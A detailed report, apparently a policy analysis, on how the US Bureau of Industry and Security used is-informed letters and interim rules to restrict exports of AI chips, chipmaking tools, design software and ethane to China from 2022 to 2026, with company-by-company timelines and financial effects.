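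The internal messages show that Applied Materials wanted to keep selling to SMIC despite the restrictions, but they do not disprove its account of a mistake, because a company can look for a lawful way around a rule and get the law wrong. BIS accepted in the order that the company had developed the process "with a misunderstanding" of the law. Applied Materials says the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

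Despite the misunderstanding, BIS imposed the legal maximum penalty, twice the $126.25 million value of the goods. On that calculation, the charge based on the letter accounts for about $7.8 million, or 3 percent of the total. The full penalty was the second-largest in BIS's history, Manufacturing Dive reported, after the $300 million that the hard-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023. Applied Materials could afford it. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows revenue of $14.9 billion for the six months to April 26, 2026.

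The settlement also includes a three-year denial of export privileges, which could cost the company much more than the payment. BIS suspended the denial on condition that Applied Materials pay on time and complete two audits of its compliance with the controls on China, the second due in July 2028. If the company fails to meet these conditions, BIS can activate the denial. Applied Materials earned about 90 percent of its revenue outside the United States during the period of the violations.

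## 2022: letters about AI chips and tools, then a published rule

The SMIC letters concerned one chipmaker, but in the summer of 2022 BIS wrote to five American companies about much larger groups of customers. The letters required Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to get licenses to supply advanced chip factories across China, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to get licenses to sell their most powerful AI chips to anyone in the country. On October 7 BIS issued a rule that applied similar restrictions to every exporter and went well beyond them.

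### Tools for fabs below 14 nanometers

BIS wrote to the toolmakers first. According to *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022), the letters prohibited them from exporting chipmaking equipment without a license to Chinese factories with processes below 14 nanometers. When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it had applied the presumption of denial only to items uniquely required at 10 nanometers and below. The new letters set the threshold at an older generation of chips and covered other companies' fabs as well as SMIC's.

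Lam disclosed the change on its July 27 earnings call, when an analyst asked about export controls. It said it had recently received notice of broader restrictions on shipments to fabs operating below 14 nanometers (Lam Research, 2022). To the best of its understanding, the restriction focused on foundries (contract chipmakers) and did not cover DRAM, the main working memory in computers. When another analyst asked about foreign companies' fabs in China, Lam was unsure how far the restriction went, despite having direct notice from the government, and said it would assume, "at this point", that it applied to all such production in the country.

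Lam did not say how much revenue it expected to lose. It had already allowed for the restriction in its forecast of $4.9 billion for the September quarter. Lam had earned 31 percent of its revenue in China in the previous quarter, but it declined to say how much of its business there came from fabs below 14 nanometers.

Two days after the call, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had contacted Lam and KLA within the previous two weeks (as recounted by TechNode, 2022), which dates the notices to the second half of July. Applied Materials did not mention a letter in its prepared remarks on August 18 (Applied Materials, *Q3 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call*, 2022). By September 12, all three toolmakers had publicly acknowledged their letters, according to Freifeld and Alper.

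### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

On August 26 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quoted that date from Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia submitted the filing on August 31, and AMD reported restrictions on its own chips the same day, according to Fortune (2022).

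The requirement also covered Nvidia's DGX computers and any other system containing the two chips. It extended to future Nvidia chips that met thresholds roughly equivalent to the A100, as Converge Digest (2022) reported from the filing. A future chip needed a license only if it met both thresholds, one for peak performance and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second measure matters because companies train large AI models on many chips at once, and slow connections leave fast chips idle.

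Nvidia said that officials wanted to address the risk of military use or diversion in China, according to PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) connected the letter to section 744.21, the military end-use section BIS had used for SMIC. That section fits the government's explanation, and section 744.23 did not yet exist. But the Nvidia letter restricted sales to every customer in China, including ordinary internet companies, while the SMIC letters concerned one company that officials suspected of military ties.

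Nvidia's sales forecast of August 24, two days before the notice, included about $400 million in possible sales to China that might now need a license. Its shares had their biggest intraday fall since March 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). On September 1 the company announced that the government had authorized the exports it needed to keep developing the H100, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported. Nvidia could also support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and handle orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. The company mentioned no license for Chinese customers.

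The $400 million was a poor guide to Nvidia's actual loss. The company had said it would offer Chinese customers alternative products. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reported that the restrictions had reduced revenue but that other factors had largely offset the decline. Data-center revenue rose 31 percent from a year earlier, despite weakness in China.

AMD had less to lose from its letter, which covered the MI250 and MI250X. It sold few of these chips, and most went into American and European supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*. The company expected no material effect on its business.

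| Company | What needed a license | Date of notice | Public disclosure | Sales at stake | Days from notice to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | Tools for Chinese fabs below 14 nanometers | About July 15–27 | July 27 | No figure given | 72–84 |
| KLA | Same | About July 15–29 | By September 12 | No figure known | 70–84 |
| Applied Materials | Same | Not public | By September 12 | No figure known | Unknown |
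| Nvidia | A100, H100, comparable future chips and systems containing them | August 26 | August 31 | About $400 million in one quarter | 42 |
| AMD | MI250 and MI250X | August | August 31 | No material effect expected | At least 37 |

### How BIS made the rule

BIS officials told GAO that they had begun work on the rule in spring 2022, so they were already preparing it when they sent the letters. Freifeld and Alper reported on September 12 that the Commerce Department planned to publish it the following month. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had told its members to expect one or more rules before the November elections.

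A rule takes longer to write than a letter partly because it has to work for companies that BIS has never contacted. Officials can name the A100 in a letter to Nvidia, but in a rule they have to describe such a chip by its technical specifications, so that a small chip designer can tell whether its own product is covered. They also have to write definitions, exceptions and a policy for reviewing license applications, and fit them into the existing regulations. For this rule, the departments on the End-User Review Committee also had to approve changes to the Entity List entries of 28 Chinese organizations.

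US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them before the final version takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is exempt from this requirement and issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which it could still revise after reading the comments. Companies had until December 12 to comment, more than two months after the first restrictions took effect. BIS justified acting before it had collected comments by citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. A proposed rule would also have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

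The Federal Register version of a rule has two main parts. In the preamble, the agency explains its reasons. The regulatory text that follows consists of numbered instructions for amending particular sections of the EAR, and each instruction can have its own effective date. BIS used three dates in this rule:

- October 7 for its new controls on certain chipmaking machines;
- October 12 for the restrictions on US persons;
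- October 21 for the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, and for new foreign direct product rules, which bring some foreign-made items under the EAR if their makers used US technology or tools.

For chips, the rule's staggered effective dates prolonged the advantage that the letters had given companies that didn't receive one. A competitor of Nvidia without a letter could keep selling comparable chips to ordinary Chinese customers until October 21, eight weeks after Nvidia had to stop.

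BIS also included a "savings clause" for goods already on their way. If an item was on a dock for loading or traveling to a port of export on October 7, the exporter could ship it without a new license as long as it left before November 7. The clause applied only to goods that could have shipped without a license before the rule. It did not help Nvidia ship A100s to China, because those chips had needed a license since August.

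A temporary general license also protected supply chains that passed through China on the way to other countries. It let companies that were not from China or certain other countries continue to assemble, test and distribute the restricted chips in China until April 7, 2023, provided the final customers were elsewhere. Each company had to record the recipient's name, address and headquarters location. Any company that met the published conditions could use the license without applying, whereas Nvidia had needed individual authorizations for its work in China.

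### What changed for companies

The rule extended the chip restrictions to Nvidia's competitors. Freifeld and Alper noted that Intel and the startup Cerebras were pursuing the market for AI computing. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro sold servers containing the A100. The letter to Nvidia had stopped the company from shipping its own systems to China, but it had not bound server makers that already had A100s in stock. BIS now required anyone exporting the chips, or computers containing them, to get a license.

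Companies could also read the technical thresholds. BIS added entries to the Commerce Control List for high-performance chips and for computers built with them. It defined a supercomputer, for example, as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and the space is roughly a cube 35 feet on each side. An exporter could check a customer's plans against these numbers without asking BIS for an interpretation. But chip designers could also see how far to reduce a product's performance to avoid the restriction. BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023.

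The rule went further than the toolmakers' letters. It covered factories making certain memory chips, while Lam had understood its letter to focus on foundries. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam stopped supplying the Chinese memory maker YMTC with equipment for flash memory with 128 or more layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. For certain items, BIS also required a license when the exporter did not know whether a factory could make advanced chips.

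The toolmakers now forecast much larger losses. On October 12, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the rule would cut its sales by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, in a quarter with less than three weeks left. It expected a similar loss the next quarter. Lam said the restrictions could cost it up to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported. If both companies' earlier forecasts had already allowed for the letters, as Lam said its forecast had, these figures mostly reflect what the rule added. Both companies also had to stop some services and sales of parts.

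The rule treated existing chips more leniently than newly listed chipmaking machines. Under standing license exceptions, a company could still repair chips it had lawfully exported to China or update their software, unless the work was for a supercomputer or an advanced fab. The only exception for the newly listed machines covered certain shipments for the US government.

BIS estimated in the rule that it would receive about 1,700 additional license applications a year, including 1,600 for chips, computers and related items. Companies could challenge that estimate or any other part of the rule in their comments. BIS specifically asked them whether the chip controls should be broader or different, and how much their supply chains depended on companies in China. They could submit commercially sensitive evidence confidentially if they also provided a public version.

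BIS did not mention any of the five letters in the rule's preamble. The evidence linking them to the rule is what Reuters' sources said and the partial overlap in what the letters and the rule restricted. For instance, Nvidia's letter covered Russia as well as China, but the new license requirement for chips applied only to China. BIS already had separate controls on exports to Russia.

### Informing every American at once

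BIS also used its power to issue is-informed letters in the rule itself. Section 744.6 of the EAR already restricted US persons' "support" for certain weapons programs and military-intelligence activities abroad. The restriction covered work on foreign-made goods that are not subject to the EAR. In October 2022 BIS amended the section to inform all US persons that some support for chipmaking in China also required a license.

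The legal reasoning was that advanced chips can help engineers model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, so someone who helps a Chinese fab produce them may be supporting a weapons program, even if the fab's known customers are phone makers. BIS explained that the existing restrictions generally applied only when a US person knew about the prohibited use. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made the final use harder to discover.

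After the amendment, the license requirement depended on what kind of chip the fab made rather than on whether the American involved knew of a weapons program. For example, an American engineer who repairs a Japanese etching machine in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips needs a license, even if the machine contains too little American technology to be subject to the EAR, because the restriction applies to the engineer's work. An American who arranges the delivery of a foreign machine to the fab also needs a license.

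BIS also required US persons to get a license to supply or service certain types of foreign equipment if they could not determine what kind of chips the factory made. They also needed a license for machines that matched the technical description of the newly restricted American equipment, whatever chips the factory made.

The notice took effect on October 12, five days after BIS issued the rule. The savings clause covered shipments of goods, so engineers working in Chinese fabs did not get the extra month. On an analysts' call the following week, Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, said the company had "ceased shipments and support as required".

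BIS had created the Entity List in 1997 in a similar way, by informing all exporters about one university. The 2022 notice described a kind of factory rather than naming a customer, so US persons had to find out which factories fit.

### The complaint about unequal treatment

Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said at a defense-industry conference in 2023 that some companies considered is-informed letters unfair. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*, she said a company could lose the right to sell a product in China while a competitor without a letter kept selling a similar one. The restricted products often weren't on the published control list, so the competitor might not know that officials considered them dangerous. The Semiconductor Industry Association had also objected to the 2022 letters. Fischer was seeing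 "more and more" of the letters, which Lowenstein Sandler had described as rare a year earlier, in September 2022.

In 2022 the government said it would normally turn the letters' restrictions into general rules later. A senior Commerce official told Reuters that "we look to codify any restrictions that are in is-informed letters". In the meantime, the letters could stop sales without waiting for the full rulemaking process.

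Nvidia's forecast supports the government's argument for acting quickly. The $400 million in possible Chinese sales was for a quarter ending in October, as S&P Global noted, and the rule's chip controls didn't take effect until October 21. Without the letter, Nvidia could have shipped most of those chips before it needed a license. Chinese customers would also have had reason to order more once Reuters reported on September 12 that a rule was coming.

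The unequal treatment was probably limited for AI chips, because BIS had written to the two dominant American suppliers and the rule covered their competitors within two months. Fischer's objection is stronger when BIS writes to one of several equally strong companies, or when no rule follows.

A US rule does not fully solve the problem for toolmakers, because many of their competitors are foreign. American officials were already asking allies to adopt similar restrictions. Clete Willems, a trade official in the first Trump administration, told Reuters that this was a reason to prefer broad regulations over individual letters. Japanese or Dutch officials could copy a published threshold into their own rules, but not a confidential letter to Lam.

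## 2023 to 2025: letters used alone, turned into rules or withdrawn

In 2022 BIS sent letters first and published a rule later. In October 2023 it announced a rule first, then used a notice to make it take effect sooner. Over the next two years officials used letters for other purposes, and in July 2025, during trade talks with China, they withdrew several for which they had never published a rule.

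### Nvidia loses its month of notice

On October 17, 2023, BIS announced an update to the October 2022 chip controls. The new limits covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the 2022 limits. In a filing, Nvidia (2023) listed both among the products that would need a license, along with the A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card. BIS set November 17 as the effective date because a delay would help companies comply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

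On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to some of these chips. Nvidia disclosed this the next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The notice covered data-center chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected, but not the L40 or the RTX 4090.

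Reuters (2023) reported that Nvidia did not explain the acceleration and that the Commerce Department declined to comment. Officials probably wanted to stop a rush of shipments. Fortune (2023), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some orders meant for 2024 before the rule took effect. About $5 billion in Chinese orders was at risk. In the preamble to the rule, BIS had warned against long delays, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

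The notice made a difference for 25 days, until the rule took effect for every exporter. Nvidia expected no near-term effect on its earnings. AMD did not respond to Reuters' questions and Intel said only that it was reviewing the regulations, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's competitors also had to comply early.

### SMIC's most advanced factory

In late 2023 the Commerce Department sent SMIC's American suppliers dozens of letters suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, the company's most advanced factory. Alper and Freifeld (2024) reported the letters on February 21 in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, citing two people familiar with the matter. The SMIC letters are the closest precedent for the Hua Hong letters because officials singled out one plant.

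The trigger was Huawei's release in August 2023 of the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. Analysts who took the phone apart concluded that SMIC had made the chip, and experts believed that only SMIC South was capable of making it.

The October 2022 rule had effectively banned American supplies to such a factory, but it let companies keep using licenses they already held. Those licenses were generally valid for four years, so one issued just before the rule could have lasted until October 2026. Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, gases, chemicals and products for handling wafers, was still shipping to SMIC South under a license. The letters halted millions of dollars' worth of its shipments. Entegris confirmed that it had received them and stopped shipping.

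These letters suspended licenses the department had granted, so they were not is-informed letters in the strict sense. SMIC was on the Entity List, and its suppliers already needed licenses. BIS has a separate power to suspend licenses under part 750 of the EAR, which requires no finding of "unacceptable risk" under part 744. The suspensions also avoided much of the unfairness that companies complained of in 2022, because American competitors without a license were already barred from selling to SMIC and could not take Entegris's business.

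Lita Shon-Roy, head of the market research firm Techcet, told Reuters that SMIC South could probably replace most of the American chemicals and parts with supplies from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. She estimated that a sudden loss of American supplies might interrupt production for three to nine months, depending on the plant's inventories, because it would have to test each replacement. The interruption would be shorter if SMIC had already done the testing. Many American suppliers had stopped selling to the plant before the letters went out, which gave SMIC reason to prepare.

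Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the department's delay "negligent work". BIS had known since 2022 what kind of factory it wanted to restrict, but acted against the remaining licenses only after the phone was on sale. No end date for the suspensions is public.

### TSMC and the foundry rule

In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent a letter to a foreign company, TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC chip inside, which TSMC reported to the department. The chip matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo.

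The letter restricted shipments to China of chips at 7 nanometers or below for AI accelerators and graphics processors, according to The Hindu's *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), a Reuters report based on one person familiar with the matter. TSMC told affected customers that it would stop deliveries on Monday, November 11. The Chinese trade site Ijiwei reported this the Friday before, so the restriction became public through TSMC's customers before it took effect.

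BIS could restrict chips made in TSMC's Taiwanese factories only if the chips were subject to the EAR. They probably were, under the foreign direct product rules, because TSMC uses American tools. BIS did not have to prove that every Chinese customer was working for Huawei. It stopped shipments of a whole class of chips, which Reuters reported would let officials assess whether other companies were diverting them.

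A foundry knows which process it uses to make a chip, but relies on the designer to tell it how the finished product will perform and who will use it. BIS believed that some designers had lied about both, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The foundry could then apply the wrong export classification in good faith.

BIS addressed this problem for all foundries in a rule announced on January 15, 2025. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips fall into the restricted category of data-center AI chips, and so need a license, unless it can show otherwise. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways to do so:

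- an approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors;
- an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

Under the last two options, the foundry relies less on what the designer tells it. A chip needs many transistors to do AI work well, and a company that handles the finished chip can check the count. The rule also created a process for approving more designers and packaging companies, and required better reporting on transactions with newer customers. On the same day, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other parties to the Entity List.

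The rule took effect on January 16, 66 days after TSMC stopped its deliveries. Companies did not have to comply with the new requirements until January 31, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A rival foundry without a letter therefore had up to 81 days when only the older controls applied to it. BIS could hardly have moved faster by issuing a rule, since when it wrote to TSMC it still had not published a separate package of chip restrictions planned for August.

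### Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. The chip calculated more slowly than the restricted ones but could move data in and out of memory quickly, which is useful for running a large AI model. BIS issued three more rules on advanced chips in December 2024 and January 2025 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025), and Nvidia kept selling the H20.

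On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters or parent companies there. Nvidia (2025) reported in its filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed both notices the next day.

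The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Section 744.23 covers that end use, so the notice probably rested on paragraph (b) of that section, which also best fits the Hua Hong letters. Some public evidence supported the concern. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, a policy group argued that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the existing limits on supercomputers.

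Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. It eventually booked $4.5 billion, almost as much as the $4.6 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia (2025) reported for the same quarter. In 2022 Nvidia had largely offset its losses elsewhere, but by 2025 it held billions of dollars' worth of H20 chips that it could no longer deliver to their main market. The chips had few other buyers because they were designed for one country's rules.

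AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 in the same week and estimated its own charges at up to about $800 million.

The government became more willing to approve license applications in July. Nvidia announced on July 14 that officials had assured it they would grant licenses for the H20, and AMD expected to resume MI308 sales once its applications were approved. In August both companies agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in China. The license requirement stayed in place, so the government could stop approving applications without sending a new letter.

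### Forty days without chip-design software

In May 2025 BIS wrote to the three companies that dominate the market for electronic design automation (EDA) software, which are Cadence and Synopsys of the United States and the EDA business of Germany's Siemens. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits, simulate them and check for errors before a factory makes the chip.

Cadence's letter, dated May 23, required a license for software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 of the Commerce Control List whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS had determined that these shipments posed an unacceptable risk of military end use, according to the filing quoted in The Fly's *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* (2025).

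The law firm Kirkland & Ellis considered this a new use of the instrument because BIS had treated all of China as the risk instead of naming particular buyers. But the 2022 letter to Nvidia had also covered every customer in the country, so the approach was less novel than the firm suggested. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), a Chinese company could keep using software already installed on its own computers, but the suppliers could no longer provide updates, patches or other services.

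On May 28, Synopsys (2025) forecast revenue of $1.755 billion to $1.785 billion for the quarter ending July 31, assuming that export controls would not change. The letter to Synopsys changed them the next day. In a statement about the letter, Synopsys (2025) suspended its guidance for the quarter and the full year. Its shares lost more than 10 percent in two days, according to Bloomberg's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

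BIS rescinded all three companies' restrictions on July 2. Cadence's had lasted 40 days and Synopsys's 34. The date of Siemens's letter is not public. On July 3 Siemens announced that it had restored full access and resumed sales and support to Chinese customers, while Cadence and Synopsys were still working to restore access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

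The letter was in force for 34 of the 92 days in Synopsys's quarter. In September, Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $1.740 billion for the quarter, $15 million below the bottom of the May forecast and $30 million below its midpoint. The real shortfall was larger, because the forecast had excluded Ansys, an engineering-software company that Synopsys bought on July 17, while the reported revenue included two weeks of Ansys's sales.

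The weakness was in the design IP business, which sells ready-made circuit blocks for customers to build into their chips. Its revenue fell 8 percent from a year earlier to $428 million. On the company's earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst estimated that the business had missed expectations by about $120 million.

Only part of that can be due to the letter. Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive, also blamed problems at a major foundry customer and some of the company's own decisions about which products to develop. Synopsys gave no separate figure for the effect of the restrictions. Its business in China had improved from the previous quarter, though it remained weak.

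Ghazi warned analysts not to assume that the harm had ended with the restriction. On the Synopsys (2025) earnings call, he said Chinese customers were now asking whether to make multi-year commitments to the company and whether they could finish a chip once they had started it. He said the restriction lasted six weeks, slightly longer than the dates of either American company's letters indicate. A chip project takes much longer than that, so a customer has to consider the possibility of another letter. The design IP business did not return to year-over-year growth until the quarter that Synopsys (2026) reported in August 2026.

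### Ethane tankers that could sail but not unload

On the day BIS wrote to Cadence, it also wrote to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company. Enterprise exports ethane, which chemical plants turn into ethylene, a raw material for plastics. The letter required Enterprise to get a license before supplying ethane or butane of at least 95 percent purity to any party in China.

As with the software, BIS relied on section 744.21(b), the military end-use clause, and cited a specific concern about military-civil fusion. Enterprise Products Partners' *Form 8-K* (2025), which made the letter public, reports that the United States exported about 492,000 barrels of ethane a day in 2024 and sent 46 percent of it to China. Enterprise's terminal on the Houston Ship Channel loaded about 85,000 barrels a day for Chinese markets.

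Enterprise applied for emergency permission to ship three cargoes totaling about 2.2 million barrels, or 26 days of its normal exports to China. BIS told the company in early June that it intended to refuse. Enterprise had 20 days to respond, and the refusals would become final after 45 days unless the company heard otherwise, according to Enterprise Products Partners (2025). BIS had dropped the butane requirement, and a new letter of June 1 covered only ethane. Another exporter, Energy Transfer, received its letter on June 3, Reuters reported.

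On June 25 BIS relaxed the terms in a new letter to Enterprise. A second Enterprise Products Partners *Form 8-K* (2025) reproduces it in full. The letter allowed the company to load ethane for Chinese customers, transport it and anchor in foreign ports, but not to unload it in China or deliver it to a Chinese buyer without further authorization. Energy Transfer received the same permission.

BIS rescinded the requirement for both companies on July 2, the day it lifted the software restrictions. Somasekhar and Freifeld of Reuters reported that eight vessels were soon heading for China. An analyst at the shipping-data firm Vortexa expected July exports to reach 240,000 barrels a day, slightly above the 2024 average of 227,000.

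### Security controls or bargaining counters

BIS justified the software and ethane letters as security measures, the only basis section 744.21(b) gave it for sending them. The security argument is strong for the software. China's chip designers depend on American EDA tools, and Reuters had reported in December 2023 that a designer partly owned by SMIC still had access to them. An official who wanted to slow Chinese AI chip development, since some of the chips may serve the armed forces, would have reason to restrict the software even without trade talks under way.

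The case for ethane is much weaker. Chemical plants use it to make plastics, and BIS identified no particular military product or buyer in the terms Enterprise disclosed. A reference to military-civil fusion could justify restricting almost any industrial material.

The timing of the letters suggests that they were used for bargaining. Washington had accused Beijing of slowing shipments of rare earths, the metals that carmakers and other manufacturers need for magnets. The US government then ordered a broad range of companies to stop shipping goods to China without a license and revoked some suppliers' existing licenses, according to Baird Maritime's *US terminal operator warns its ethane, butane exports to China could fall*. In June the two governments agreed that China would ease its curbs on critical minerals and the United States would remove certain export controls. BIS rescinded the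 software and ethane letters less than a month later and gave no sign that it had reassessed the military risk.

Bloomberg's *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (2025) described the curbs as leverage in trade negotiations. In June, Kirkland & Ellis predicted that the administration might retract the letters if relations with China improved, which is what happened. The June 25 letter also makes more sense as a partial concession than as a security measure. The administration had little reason to let tankers carry ethane to Chinese ports if it was dangerous in Chinese hands, but a cargo waiting offshore showed Beijing what it would gain from a deal.

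The H20 restriction began differently from the wave of letters in May. The government gave a specific technical concern, set no time limit and acted several weeks earlier. But when it reversed its position in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the negotiations over rare earths, so a restriction adopted for security reasons had become something officials could trade.

Both readings can be true of the software controls, because a control has to hurt the other side to be worth bargaining over. Officials may also have decided that losing access to rare earths was a greater danger than letting Chinese engineers update their software. But the only test under the clause is whether there is an unacceptable risk of military use, not what the United States could get in return for accepting that risk. Since BIS does not have to show its evidence, a company that receives a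 letter can't tell whether officials mean the restriction to last for years or until the next round of talks.

### How a letter ends

Letters do not expire on their own, so the outcome depends on what BIS does next. In these cases, BIS replaced the letter with a rule, approved licenses under it, narrowed its terms or rescinded it.

| Recipient | What BIS restricted | How the public learned | First notice | What ended or eased it | Days |
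|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-center AI chips | Company filing | October 23, 2023 | Rule took effect | 25 |
| SMIC's suppliers | Supplies to SMIC South | Unnamed sources | Late 2023 | No end date known | Unknown |
| TSMC | AI chips at 7 nanometers or below | Chinese trade press, then an unnamed source | Shortly before November 11, 2024 | Foundry rule took effect | 66 from the halt |
| Nvidia | H20 | Company filing | April 9, 2025 | Assurance of licenses | 96 |
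| AMD | MI308 | Company filing | April 2025 | Prospect of licenses | About 90 |
| Cadence | Design software | Company filing | May 23, 2025 | Rescission | 40 |
| Synopsys | Design software | Company statement | May 29, 2025 | Rescission | 34 |
| Siemens | Design software | Company confirmation | May 2025 | Rescission | Unknown |
| Enterprise | Ethane and, briefly, butane | Company filing | May 23, 2025 | Rescission | 40 |
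| Energy Transfer | Ethane | Company filing | June 3, 2025 | Rescission | 29 |

A senior Biden administration official described turning letters into rules as the normal course. In April 2026, however, Freifeld observed that the Trump administration had used letters fairly often but had not always turned their restrictions into regulations. Competitors without a letter can therefore no longer expect the same limits to apply to everyone soon, and the recipient's disadvantage may last indefinitely or end suddenly.

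Almost everything known about the 2025 letters comes from the recipients. Most are listed companies that must tell investors about events that could affect their business, and Enterprise went further by publishing its correspondence. A private company, or a large one for which the lost sales are minor, might never disclose a letter. The number of letters BIS sent in these years is therefore unknown, and the known cases probably overrepresent letters that cost a company a lot of money.

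A company remains liable for violations it committed while a letter was in force, even after BIS rescinds the letter. When BIS lifted the ethane requirement, it reminded Enterprise to keep its shipping records, including those for shipments made during the restriction. If Enterprise had unloaded a cargo in China in June without permission, BIS could still have pursued the violation after July 2.

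## 2026: the letters on two Hua Hong factories and what followed

The Hua Hong letters became public because two unnamed people described them to Reuters the week after the Commerce Department sent them, whereas recipients disclosed most of the 2025 letters. The department declined to comment, and Hua Hong, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nearly everything publicly known about the letters comes from that one report, in which no named source confirmed their date, recipients or terms.

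### What Reuters reported

The department sent the letters in the week of April 20 to "at least a handful of companies", Freifeld reported. The letters restricted certain tools "and other materials" destined for two facilities that US officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips. The two were Fab 6 in Shanghai and Fab 8a, which is not listed on Hua Hong's website and which the sources believed was still under construction. Reuters did not list the restricted goods, so "other materials" could mean chemicals, wafers or spare parts.

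The sources said the letters were also meant to prevent shipments to Huali, which could mean every Huali plant or only Fab 6. Suppliers would need to know which, because Huali also makes much older chips, at 40 nanometers and above, which the published controls on advanced-node chips do not cover.

Freifeld reported only that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among those "believed" to have received a letter. Other publications dropped that qualification within a day. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), a news summary from a market research firm, named the three as recipients. So did *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. Both relied solely on the Reuters report for the claim.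 FDD added that other American manufacturers might have received letters and that the restrictions might cover more Hua Hong facilities.

### Huali's 7-nanometer plans

Six weeks earlier, on March 16, Reuters had reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer process at Fab 6. Dawn also published the article as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Fab 6 was already the most advanced of the Hua Hong group's seven fabs.

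Huali began research on 7-nanometer chips at Fab 6 in 2025, with help from Chinese equipment suppliers. These included SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker that had tested its machines at a facility in Shenzhen. Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and hoped to expand later. Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was using the line for a "tape-out", in which a designer commits a finished design to a physical prototype. Biren had lost access to TSMC's factories shortly after the United States blacklisted it in 2023.

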